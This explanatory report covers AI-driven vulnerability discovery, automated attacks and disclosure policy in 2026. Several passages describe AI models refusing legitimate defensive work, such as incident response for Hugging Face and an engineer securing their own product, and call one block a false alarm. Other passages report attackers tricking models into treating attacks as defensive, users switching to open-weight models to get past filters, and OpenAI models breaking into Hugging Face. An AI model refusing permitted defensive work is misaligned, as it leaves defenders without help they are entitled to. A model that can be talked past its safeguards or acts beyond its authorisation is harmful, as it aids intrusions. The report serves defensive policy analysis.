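The evidence for AI involvement is much stronger than in May, because investigators had the attacker's software and could see which models it was connected to. The evidence about who ran the software is weaker. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that GTIG relied on Russian-language comments in the code and named no group or government.

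Data on the server suggested that the victims included French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so the attacker may have broken into some of those sites without an AI-written exploit. The news accounts don't include the number of victims or the share of exploits that worked.

Again, fuzzing had no apparent role. The system started from a flaw that somebody else had already found and fixed.

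Other attackers have automated only part of the work. GTIG saw one use a freely available set of AI agents for individual steps of an attack on the US aerospace sector. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who had a DeepSeek model choose targets, collect exploit tools and start attacks without further instructions. The attacker also carried out attacks manually, and only those had a confirmed effect.

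### How often attackers use what AI finds

*VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI were exploited. That is 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that VulnCheck gives for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely than others to attract attackers, and that people have claimed more danger than the evidence supports.

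With only 14 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. The two percentages also measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of flaws in one group that attackers have used. The 1.4% is the number of flaws of any age first seen in attacks during the half-year, divided by the number published in that time.

VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025, equal to 1.8% of the about 48,000 flaws published that year. But CyberScoop reports that attackers had used only 422 of the flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. The rest of the 884 were older.

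The 1,061 flaws also include only those that researchers found and disclosed, so the 1.3% measures how often attackers use flaws that researchers found with AI. It doesn't measure how often attackers find flaws with AI themselves, because the count would include a zero-day that an attacker found this way only if a researcher also found it with AI.

An autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and customers had little time to respond before attackers exploited it. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

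### A steady share of a growing total

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 vulnerabilities for 2026 by November 13, more than twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck put the exploited share at about 1.4% and stable. If the total doubles and the share stays the same, defenders have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, such as 1,400 out of 100,000 instead of 700 out of 50,000.

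The actual number of newly exploited flaws in 2026 is probably below 1,400. VulnCheck had recorded 495 by the end of June. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines VulnCheck's list with several others, had 674 after eight months. To reach 1,400 by mid-November, attackers would then have had to start exploiting nearly 300 new flaws a month, over three times the rate of the first eight months. If the pace of the first half continued, the year would end with about 1,000, still more than the 884 in 2025.

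Other organizations' counts also show the number of exploited vulnerabilities rising more slowly than the number published. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Cisco Talos, a security research group that used the US government's list of exploited flaws. GTIG's figures come from its September study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

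| Organization | Comparison | Published vulnerabilities | Known exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Cisco Talos | 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| GTIG | January to August 2026 with the monthly average for 2025 | Doubled between January and July | Up 67%, to 141 in eight months |

The increases in the last column differ because each organization keeps its own list and uses its own standard of evidence. VulnCheck counted 495 exploited flaws in six months, while GTIG counted 141 in eight months.

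The falling ratio doesn't show that the average flaw has become less dangerous. Zero Day Clock warns against dividing one count by the other because more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the published total without any change in attacks. Microsoft's monthly updates show how far the two counts can diverge. Before June, they covered an average of about 100 flaws each. September's update covered 975 flaws, and attackers had already used three of them. October's covered 1,415, and attackers had already used one.

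### What Google's September study adds

In the September study, half of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). GTIG rated 58% of the AI-discovered flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group in the higher categories, so the AI-discovered flaws were no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

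GTIG thinks these differences arise largely because researchers often point their agents at important systems. A fuzzer aimed at the same systems might also find more serious flaws than one aimed at random projects. GTIG adds that public data undercounts AI's discoveries, and it calls the exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not an established trend.

The study compares flaws that AI probably found with the rest, so it doesn't establish whether fuzzing contributed. A bug that an ordinary fuzzer found through a model-written harness could fall into either group, depending on what the finder disclosed.

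The study also found that exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to about 18, with zero-days rising from eight to 11. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about seven n-days a month, up from two or three. GTIG concluded that the rapid use of published flaws, rather than a surge in zero-days, drove the increase. It suggested that AI tools for analyzing patches might be helping, but did not claim to have shown this.

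The balance is less certain than that conclusion suggests, because attackers used 22 zero-days in August alone. If Otto's average of 11 a month before August is correct, zero-days averaged about 12 a month over the eight months and account for more than half of the increase. Either way, attackers are using more of both kinds of vulnerability.

### How quickly attacks begin

According to VulnCheck, the median time from a vulnerability's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. That suggests attackers are moving faster, but VulnCheck's other measures show little change.

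Attackers had already used 23.4% of the newly exploited flaws by the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025. The 2024 figure was 23.6% (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*), so there is no clear trend. About 200 vulnerabilities went from publication to known exploitation within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The fall in the median therefore seems to come from flaws that attackers began using after the first month. Quicker detection of attacks would also lower the median, even if attackers' behavior hadn't changed.

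In individual cases, attacks can follow much sooner. In late August, attackers were exploiting two zero-days in PaperCut, a system for managing printers. Riley reports that after the flaws became public, researchers and the security company Huntress used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a new campaign began, hitting hundreds of organizations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, believes those attackers also used models to build their exploits.

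Exploits published quickly may not work. After an update on October 21 fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Peterson (2026) reports in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits are now common for well-known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's reviewers most often reject a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub because it contains no exploit code. The number of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of danger, much like the number of crashes.

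### Why a patch can be worth more than a crash

Suppose the greeting-card company releases a version that rejects messages longer than 100 characters. An attacker who compares it with the old version can find the faulty function and see what kind of card would trigger the flaw, without needing a harness or a way around the checksum. The company has also done the triage by judging the bug real and worth fixing.

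An attacker who starts from a new crash has to do all of this first, and the crash may turn out to be harmless. Riley reports a similar argument from GTIG. A patch limits how much a model has to study, so attackers may find it more efficient to exploit n-days than to search whole programs for zero-days.

Many machines usually still lack the update that fixes a known flaw. More than half of the flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers use in 2025 were already public before that year. Old flaws may be enough for someone who wants to break into as many websites as possible, but a spy who wants access to one well-maintained system still has reason to pay for a zero-day.

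The two kinds of attack can also follow each other closely. IntelFusions' *Four espionage groups shared one Chrome exploit kit* (2026) describes an attack that combined two flaws in V8 with one in Windows. Google fixed the V8 flaws on September 3 and 8, and attackers were using the first before its fix came out. Within days, four espionage groups were using the same exploit chain. The public fixes to V8's code may have given them a head start. Proofpoint, which investigated, found signs that AI might have been involved but drew no conclusion.

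When defenders find and fix more flaws, they also give attackers more patches to study, which may make users who are slow to update easier to attack for a while. That trade-off also affects how long finders should keep the details of a flaw private.

### What never enters the record

A successful zero-day attack may leave no public trace. If it lasted the average lifespan RAND measured, a zero-day an attacker found with an AI model this spring would stay secret into the 2030s. VulnCheck also cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a vulnerability is published, so the number of 2026 vulnerabilities known to be exploited will keep rising.

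Official lists can omit flaws that attackers have been seen using. VulnCheck runs real, deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on these computers using 61 of the newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were on the US government's list.

The attackers that investigators catch may not be typical either. Unsupervised AI agents leave traces that are easy to detect, and the operator of exploit_agent left a server open to outsiders. A more careful group could use the same methods without being noticed. GTIG can also study requests sent to Gemini, but not those sent to an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer.

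Investigators can miss an attacker's use of AI or infer it wrongly. An attacker can remove comments and formatting like those that revealed AI use in the May exploit. An attacker who has never used a model might also appear to have used one after copying a researcher's AI-written exploit from a public site.

Fuzzing is even harder to detect, because it happens on the attacker's machine before the attack and the victim sees only the exploit. A fuzzer, a code-reading agent or a person could have found the same memory error in V8, and the exploit might look the same in each case. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't use model-guided fuzzers.

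The software that attackers choose offers a little more evidence. A third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026 were in website management systems, many in WordPress add-ons. Those add-ons are mostly written in PHP, which prevents most of the memory errors that ordinary fuzzers look for. Fuzzing would be more useful against the browsers and network equipment that attackers also often target, because much of that software is written in C and C++.

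Exploitation counts can't measure what fuzzing does for defenders either. If Google's fuzzers find a bug in V8 and Google fixes it before an attacker notices, the bug doesn't appear in VulnCheck's data. More discoveries like the exploit_agent server would help clarify what fuzzing does for attackers, because an attacker's own files can show how they began searching for a vulnerability.

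## Can access to these tools be restricted?

AI companies can keep their strongest models from most users for a while, but nobody can recall the fuzzers and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The fuzzer AFL++ is free, and recent open-weight models have matched the security skills of leading closed models four to seven months after the closed models' release. Restricting access can therefore give defenders a head start of a few months, which helps only if they use it to repair software.

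### A head start for selected defenders

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it had no plans to release the model to the general public. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model.

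Anthropic expected equally capable models to spread soon, possibly to developers who took less care with them. If defenders had already searched their code with Mythos Preview and fixed what it found, an attacker with a later model would find fewer flaws. This works best when similar models find similar flaws, and the duplicate reports reaching Linux and Samba suggest they often do. Free fuzzers were no substitute for Mythos Preview, which found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg that automated testing tools had missed despite running the faulty line five million times.

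By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, so at least some partners were fixing bugs as well as finding them. Open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to them, and some asked the company to slow down. These figures come from Anthropic and its partners and don't measure how many attacks the head start prevented.

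Glasswing left out everyone Anthropic hadn't chosen, including small companies whose customers faced the same attackers. Foundations closed part of that gap. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, joined Glasswing and scanned its projects' code. Each scan started from a threat model, a description of which attacks matter to that project. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less, because the AI model did less work rediscovering deliberate design decisions.

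### Checking who is asking

A list of partners can't include everyone who defends software, so Anthropic and OpenAI also let people apply for access. Both companies use classifiers, automatic filters that judge whether a request looks like dangerous security work. A flagged request may be blocked or sent to a weaker model. According to Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's program, writing ransomware stays blocked for everyone because it has almost no defensive use. Cycode says Anthropic relaxes the filters on exploiting vulnerabilities for people it has verified, since that work can help both defenders and attackers.

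Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers on October 6 and moved Glasswing's members to the highest tier. OpenAI's program, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

| Tier | Main work permitted | Who can apply | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit on an organization's users |
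| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, exploit development | Organizations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Triage, malware analysis, code review, checking patches | Organizations and individuals | Standard filters remain on the newest models |
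| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security tests, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their registration details. For Red Team Access, organizations also need evidence of their work, such as a recent CVE credit or a testing accreditation, and must attest to background checks and other controls. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team applications currently take longer. OpenAI also checks individuals' government IDs. Since September 1 it has required individuals to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. The passkey makes a verified account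 harder to steal.

Independent researchers can use Anthropic's newest Mythos model through its Defense tier, whereas Daybreak Blue relaxes the filters for individuals only on certain older models. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for advanced offensive work. A volunteer could therefore get help confirming that a crash is a real vulnerability, but might not get the kind of working exploit that revealed how severe the FreeBSD flaw was.

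An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons besides identity that an organization may not get access. The organization's main business may not be defensive, or its government might be able to force it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It bans some activities at every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working.

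There is little public evidence on how well verification keeps attackers out. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks won't prevent all misuse. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI ran the test with the models' filters off, so it shows what the models can do without safeguards, not how well the safeguards work.

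### When the filters stop defenders

Suppose the greeting-card maintainer gives a model a card that crashes the program and asks whether the card's sender could take over the computer. The maintainer needs the answer to judge how urgent the repair is, but an attacker could send the same card and question to decide whether to continue. A classifier given only the request can't distinguish the two, and attackers have an incentive to pose as defenders. teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that in recent breaches, attackers had tricked models into treating the work as defensive.

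Restrictions that block defenders as well as attackers can hurt a company in the middle of an attack. In July, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The leading US models refused to analyze data from the break-in for Hugging Face. Soni and Singh reported for Reuters that it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) also writes that restrictive models slow incident response while attackers work without such limits.

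Safeguards can interrupt ordinary maintenance on small projects. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's account of asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple security problems in a product the engineer was working on. Claude found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to having to show a passport, wait several business days and give up exemptions from data retention for permission to secure a product they already controlled. According to KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), the engineer finished the job with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model running on servers in the EU.

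Anthropic's policy allows security research on one's own systems, and the company says people can search their own source code for vulnerabilities without verification. The engineer seems to have been doing that, so the block was probably a false alarm. KIberblick cautions that this is one person's experience and that the post doesn't identify the Claude model. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. Without figures on how often this happens, it is hard to judge how much defensive work the filters prevent.

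InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that verified researchers can get a full answer from an AI tool one day and a refusal the next. Refusals matter, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, because a researcher can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The faulty code may be unreachable or may depend on a rare configuration.

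The same article shows that the filters have little effect on a well-equipped exploit business. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit buyer Crowdfense, says the company already searches for vulnerabilities and builds exploits on its own machines, mainly to keep its findings secret. Someone with the skill and hardware to run a local model can avoid the filters entirely, while a volunteer who depends on a subscription has to apply or wait.

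### Sending reports instead of the model

A company can also run the search itself and give maintainers only the results, as Anthropic does with OSS Scanner, launched in October. A project's core maintainers enroll it and can tell Anthropic what to test and which inputs an attacker might control. Anthropic scans the code and emails them the suspected flaws, with steps to reproduce each one and sometimes a patch. It later rescans the code for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed.

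The maintainer can't prompt the model, so an impostor can't use the service to attack other software. The service also reaches people whom the higher verification tiers exclude. Radare2's maintainer, pancake, applied right after the announcement and received the 372 reports about two weeks later.

Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 high- and critical-severity findings that an early version of the scanner had made in 48 projects. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was wrong. However, curl's maintainers later decided that more than half of the findings they received were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner can exaggerate severity or misunderstand what a project considers a security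 problem.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page explains that the service is for established projects with a critical effect on infrastructure and users' security. New projects and forks (modified copies of existing projects) usually don't qualify. Anthropic also intends the service for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports. This requirement is sensible because a volunteer with no time to read ten reports gains little from 300 more, but it excludes many of the neglected libraries that attackers are most likely to search first.

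TNW (2026) describes a similar restriction in security products from Anthropic's partners. The model scans a customer's code and returns a patch or an alert, but the customer can't ask it anything else, and a person has to approve each patch. Anthropic has also committed $35 million in credits for model use to a fund for open-source security, partly to get existing flaws patched, but the credits don't pay for maintainers' time.

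### What a few months are worth

These restrictions apply to models that a company runs on its own machines. An open-weight model's safeguards are easy to remove, and its maker can't cut off users who run their own copies. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on security tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

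Epoch AI's estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, given by Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of AISI's range. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also finds that Chinese models are improving but have stayed behind American ones, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Attackers don't need the best model, though, and in the Gondar tests even the older GLM-5 found 85% as many vulnerabilities as the best closed model.

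Restrictions on a model can also be short-lived, as they were for GLM-5.3. In August its maker, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), was giving access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By November the model's weights were open, and the engineer whom Claude had refused was using it.

Lawfare interprets a warning from the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to mean that the five governments no longer think they can keep strong offensive AI away from malicious users, and want organizations to prepare. Lawfare agrees, because open-weight models are already very useful for many kinds of attack.

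Supporters of restriction can accept most of this, because they only need to keep attackers from powerful models until defenders have repaired the flaws those models would find. The value of a delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders can make repairs. pancake estimates that the work behind Firefox 150's 271 fixes took roughly two months, so a lead of four to seven months was more than enough for that batch.

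For most open-source software, the delay wasn't long enough for maintainers to fix the reported flaws. Almost seven months after Glasswing began, they had patched only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported. At the pace of September and October, each extra month of delay gives users of these projects about 100 more fixes. Those fixes are worth having, but thousands of flaws would remain when attackers caught up. With more help, maintainers could repair more flaws during the same delay.

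Delay also hurts defenders outside the programs, who could have used the stronger model to fix their own code. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued after the July break-in that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions. His company distributes open models, so it has an interest in the answer, but it had just been refused help during a real attack. A short delay for the most capable models, with quick verification for individuals, would reduce that harm without giving attackers the same models on the first day.

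### Export controls

Governments tried to restrict hacking tools long before these models existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods should require an export license. In December 2013 its members added rules on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades or defeats a device's protections to take or change data, or to make a program run an outsider's instructions. They were trying to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

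The rules covered products specially designed to create, control or deliver intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself. Security researchers objected that the restriction on technical knowledge could cover an ordinary bug report. A researcher might need a license to explain a working exploit to a maintainer in another country, and the flaw would stay unfixed in the meantime.

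When the US Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licenses. The same year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan because of the legal uncertainty. The department didn't adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who had studied the overlap between attackers' and defenders' bugs, was among the experts who advised the US delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge shared for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. New US rules took effect in March 2022, with an exception for most legitimate security work.

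An ordinary fuzzer probably falls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls, because it produces inputs that crash a program and isn't specially designed to create intrusion software. The arrangement also exempts published software, which includes open-source fuzzers such as AFL++. A commercial system built to turn crashes into exploits would be much closer to what the rules describe.

Most language models are general-purpose, so the words "specially designed" probably exclude them too. GPT-6 Cyber is a harder case because OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities, and to stay within the limits that researchers set. But customers use it over the internet while the model stays on OpenAI's servers, and export rules written for software that crosses a border are a poor fit for that kind of access. The exemption for published software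 probably covers open-weight models, and China, where the GLM models come from, isn't a member of the arrangement.

In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, and its threshold measured training compute, not hacking ability. The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In 2026, the government has influenced access more directly by helping Anthropic review each new application for its Specialized tier.

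### Software that resists fuzzing

A software company can also make its released program harder to fuzz, without restricting the tools. Two research groups published ways of doing this in 2019. *Fuzzification*, by Jung, Hu and colleagues, adds delays to parts of a program that customers rarely use but fuzzers often reach. It also adds meaningless routes through the code, so that coverage feedback misleads the fuzzer, and obstructs tools that work out which input would pass a check. The company keeps an unprotected version for its own testing.

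In their tests, this reduced the number of crashes that fuzzers found in real programs by 93%. The more useful figure is that fuzzers found 67.5% fewer bugs in a standard set of programs with planted bugs. Güler, Aschermann and colleagues took a similar approach in *AntiFuzz*. They identified conditions that fuzzers rely on, such as a program running quickly and its crashes being visible from outside, and changed programs so that those conditions no longer held. They reported almost no loss of speed in normal use.

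Neither method repairs vulnerabilities. Both protect only programs released without their source code, because anyone with the source can build a copy without the obstacles. Even without the source, an attacker who knows a program well may be able to remove the obstacles. The 2019 results may overstate the protection today, because both papers came out before code-reading agents, which rely much less on running thousands of inputs a second.

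The obstacles also stop people who would have reported what they found. Customers, academic researchers and people who hunt bugs for rewards usually have only the released program, just as attackers do. They often have less time and money to get past its protections than a spy agency that wants one particular flaw. If a company tested its software badly and then shipped it with these protections, the bugs would remain, and many of the outsiders who might have reported them would not find them.

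## What rules apply to reporting and publishing flaws?

Companies that can't keep search tools from attackers can still decide when to publish the flaws those tools find. Most of the rules are policies that people and organizations that find flaws write for themselves, though governments have added some legal duties, mainly for companies that sell products. In November 2026, Google and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines because they no longer expect a flaw to stay secret for three months.

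### From 90 days to 30

A disclosure deadline runs from the day the finder tells the maintainer. Until November 13, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they met the deadline, it waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users could install the update. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero now publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028.

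Anthropic has given maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw and waited 45 days after a patch before publishing details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens both periods for flaws reported from January 1, 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days to fix flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days to fix others, and the wait after a patch will be 30 days.

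The table shows how many days after the report full details of a serious flaw would be published. It assumes that nobody gets an extension and that Anthropic's wait applies whenever the maintainer meets the deadline.

| Policy | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 50 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, until November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 80 | Day 90 |
| Google, now | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Google, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
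| Google, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | Day 65 | Day 95 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

For now, Google's new rule keeps details private longer than the old one if the patch comes out within 60 days. But if the patch comes out on day 89, users have one day instead of 30 to install it before the details appear.

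Silvanovich, of Google, argues that waiting after a patch to publish a flaw's details no longer protects anyone, because attackers with language models can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. Anthropic evidently disagrees, since it still waits. The exploit_agent case supports Google's view, but most of the quick exploits for October's PHP flaws didn't work. Full details would help attackers who can't write a working exploit without them, so a short wait probably still protects some users.

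The two companies also treat severity differently. Google gives every flaw the same deadline, because a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives maintainers longer for less serious flaws, which lets them work on the dangerous ones first. The difference matters less in practice, because Google's Project Zero reports only flaws of substantial severity.

Google uses a set date partly because of workload. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It often exchanged several messages with a company just to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, which a set date makes unnecessary.

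Google is gradually shortening the time it gives companies to fix flaws before it publishes them, because software makers warned that an immediate cut could expose users while companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also thought a harsh deadline might lead companies to fix the flaws Google reported before worse ones, or lead some to stop trying to meet it.

The PHP flaws show how tight a 30-day deadline could be. According to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026), the security team Wiz Research reported them on August 24, after using AI models to find the first one. PHP's developers acknowledged the reports on September 21, and the patches and details came out together on October 21, 58 days after the report. That would have met a 60-day deadline with two days to spare, but a 30-day deadline would have expired two days after the developers acknowledged the reports, with many websites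 still exposed.

A shorter deadline might also have produced a quicker answer, because nearly half of the 58 days passed before PHP's developers responded. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply and offers 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is stricter and records only five exceptions in 12 years. Both organizations aim to publish within seven days if attackers are already using a flaw.

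Anthropic's new 30-day and 45-day deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Most of Anthropic's reports so far have not had outside review, so the deadlines may cover only a minority of future reports.

### Proving a discovery without revealing it

A finder who stays silent until a deadline may later have trouble proving what they knew. Anthropic deals with this by publishing hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string.

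Suppose Anthropic finds the missing length check in the greeting-card program. It writes a file describing the flaw and publishes only the file's hash. After the disclosure deadline, it publishes the file. Anyone can then hash the file and compare the result with the earlier hash. If they match, Anthropic had that exact description when it published the hash.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the file's contents, which include the faulty code's location, a technical description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a hash of the proof. Guessing all of that exactly is impractical. If the file contained only a project's name and a type of bug, an attacker could hash thousands of guesses until one matched.

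Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 of these commitments on November 2. At first an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. The project's name appears only when the disclosure period ends.

The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared online. An outsider who wants firm proof of the date therefore needs an old copy of the ledger. A matching hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it first.

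The ledger has helped outsiders check whether Anthropic meets its own deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, with another 168 due within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were past the deadline and gave maintainers of the affected software 30 more days before publication.

Garrity also complained that the policy contradicted itself. In one place Anthropic said it aimed to share details after 90 days or when a patch was released, whichever came first. In another it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If the greeting-card company released a patch on day 20, the first sentence would put publication on day 20 and the second on day 65.

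The new policy has the same problem with shorter deadlines, so publication could come on day 20 or day 50. Anthropic may mean that it will publish a brief warning first and the full details later, which would be reasonable. But it doesn't explain the difference between the two dates, and maintainers need to know what will be published on each date to plan their releases.

### When a hint is enough

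Coordinated disclosure relies on a flaw staying hidden until somebody publishes the details. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, thinks this no longer works well. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security* (2026), he describes a flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, that could expose files outside the intended folder.

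The report arrived privately. Knowing only roughly what the problem was, Madhavapeddy asked an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro to examine the affected code. It found several related flaws and wrote a working exploit for a local test server in under a minute. Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly so that other developers could check it. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's website logs showed outsiders probing for the same kind of flaw.

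The probes are weak evidence, because automated scanners constantly try this attack on websites. The agent's success is more convincing, although it knew which code to search and a real rumor might be vaguer. Madhavapeddy also cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which an agent using the much older GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions and 7% when it didn't. A published description contains more than a rumor, but the gap shows how much a hint can help an attacker.

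A public fix can end a flaw's private period even if nobody leaks the report. That happened in May with a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, according to *vulnerability embargos are dead* (2026). A researcher saw the change that fixed it and published the flaw under another name. Others had noticed the change earlier.

Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, objected in April that if public models are slow and expensive, saying someone else could rediscover a flaw with one is like saying anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. A hint weakens this objection because it reduces the searching an attacker has to pay for. Stanley's interim advice was to avoid private periods unless they are necessary, and to be careful about using public AI services to write fixes for flaws that are still secret.

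This argument also affects how much a finder should say in advance. Project Zero publishes the company, the product and the report date soon after it reports a flaw. That hardly narrows an attacker's search in a product as large as Windows, but it could be a useful hint for a small library. Anthropic's ledger is safer in this respect because it omits the project's name.

Telling more defenders about a flaw lets other companies protect themselves sooner, but it also gives more people the chance to leak a hint about the flaw. Tech Brew's *the mythos black box opens* reports that Anthropic loosened the confidentiality terms its Glasswing partners had originally asked for, so that they could share important findings more widely.

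### Faster fixes and the cost in testing

If flaws stay secret for less time, maintainers need to release fixes sooner. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes this as the main lesson of Madhavapeddy's argument. Google can send frequent small updates straight to Chrome users, but Madhavapeddy can't do that for OCaml libraries because other people build them into their own software and decide when to update.

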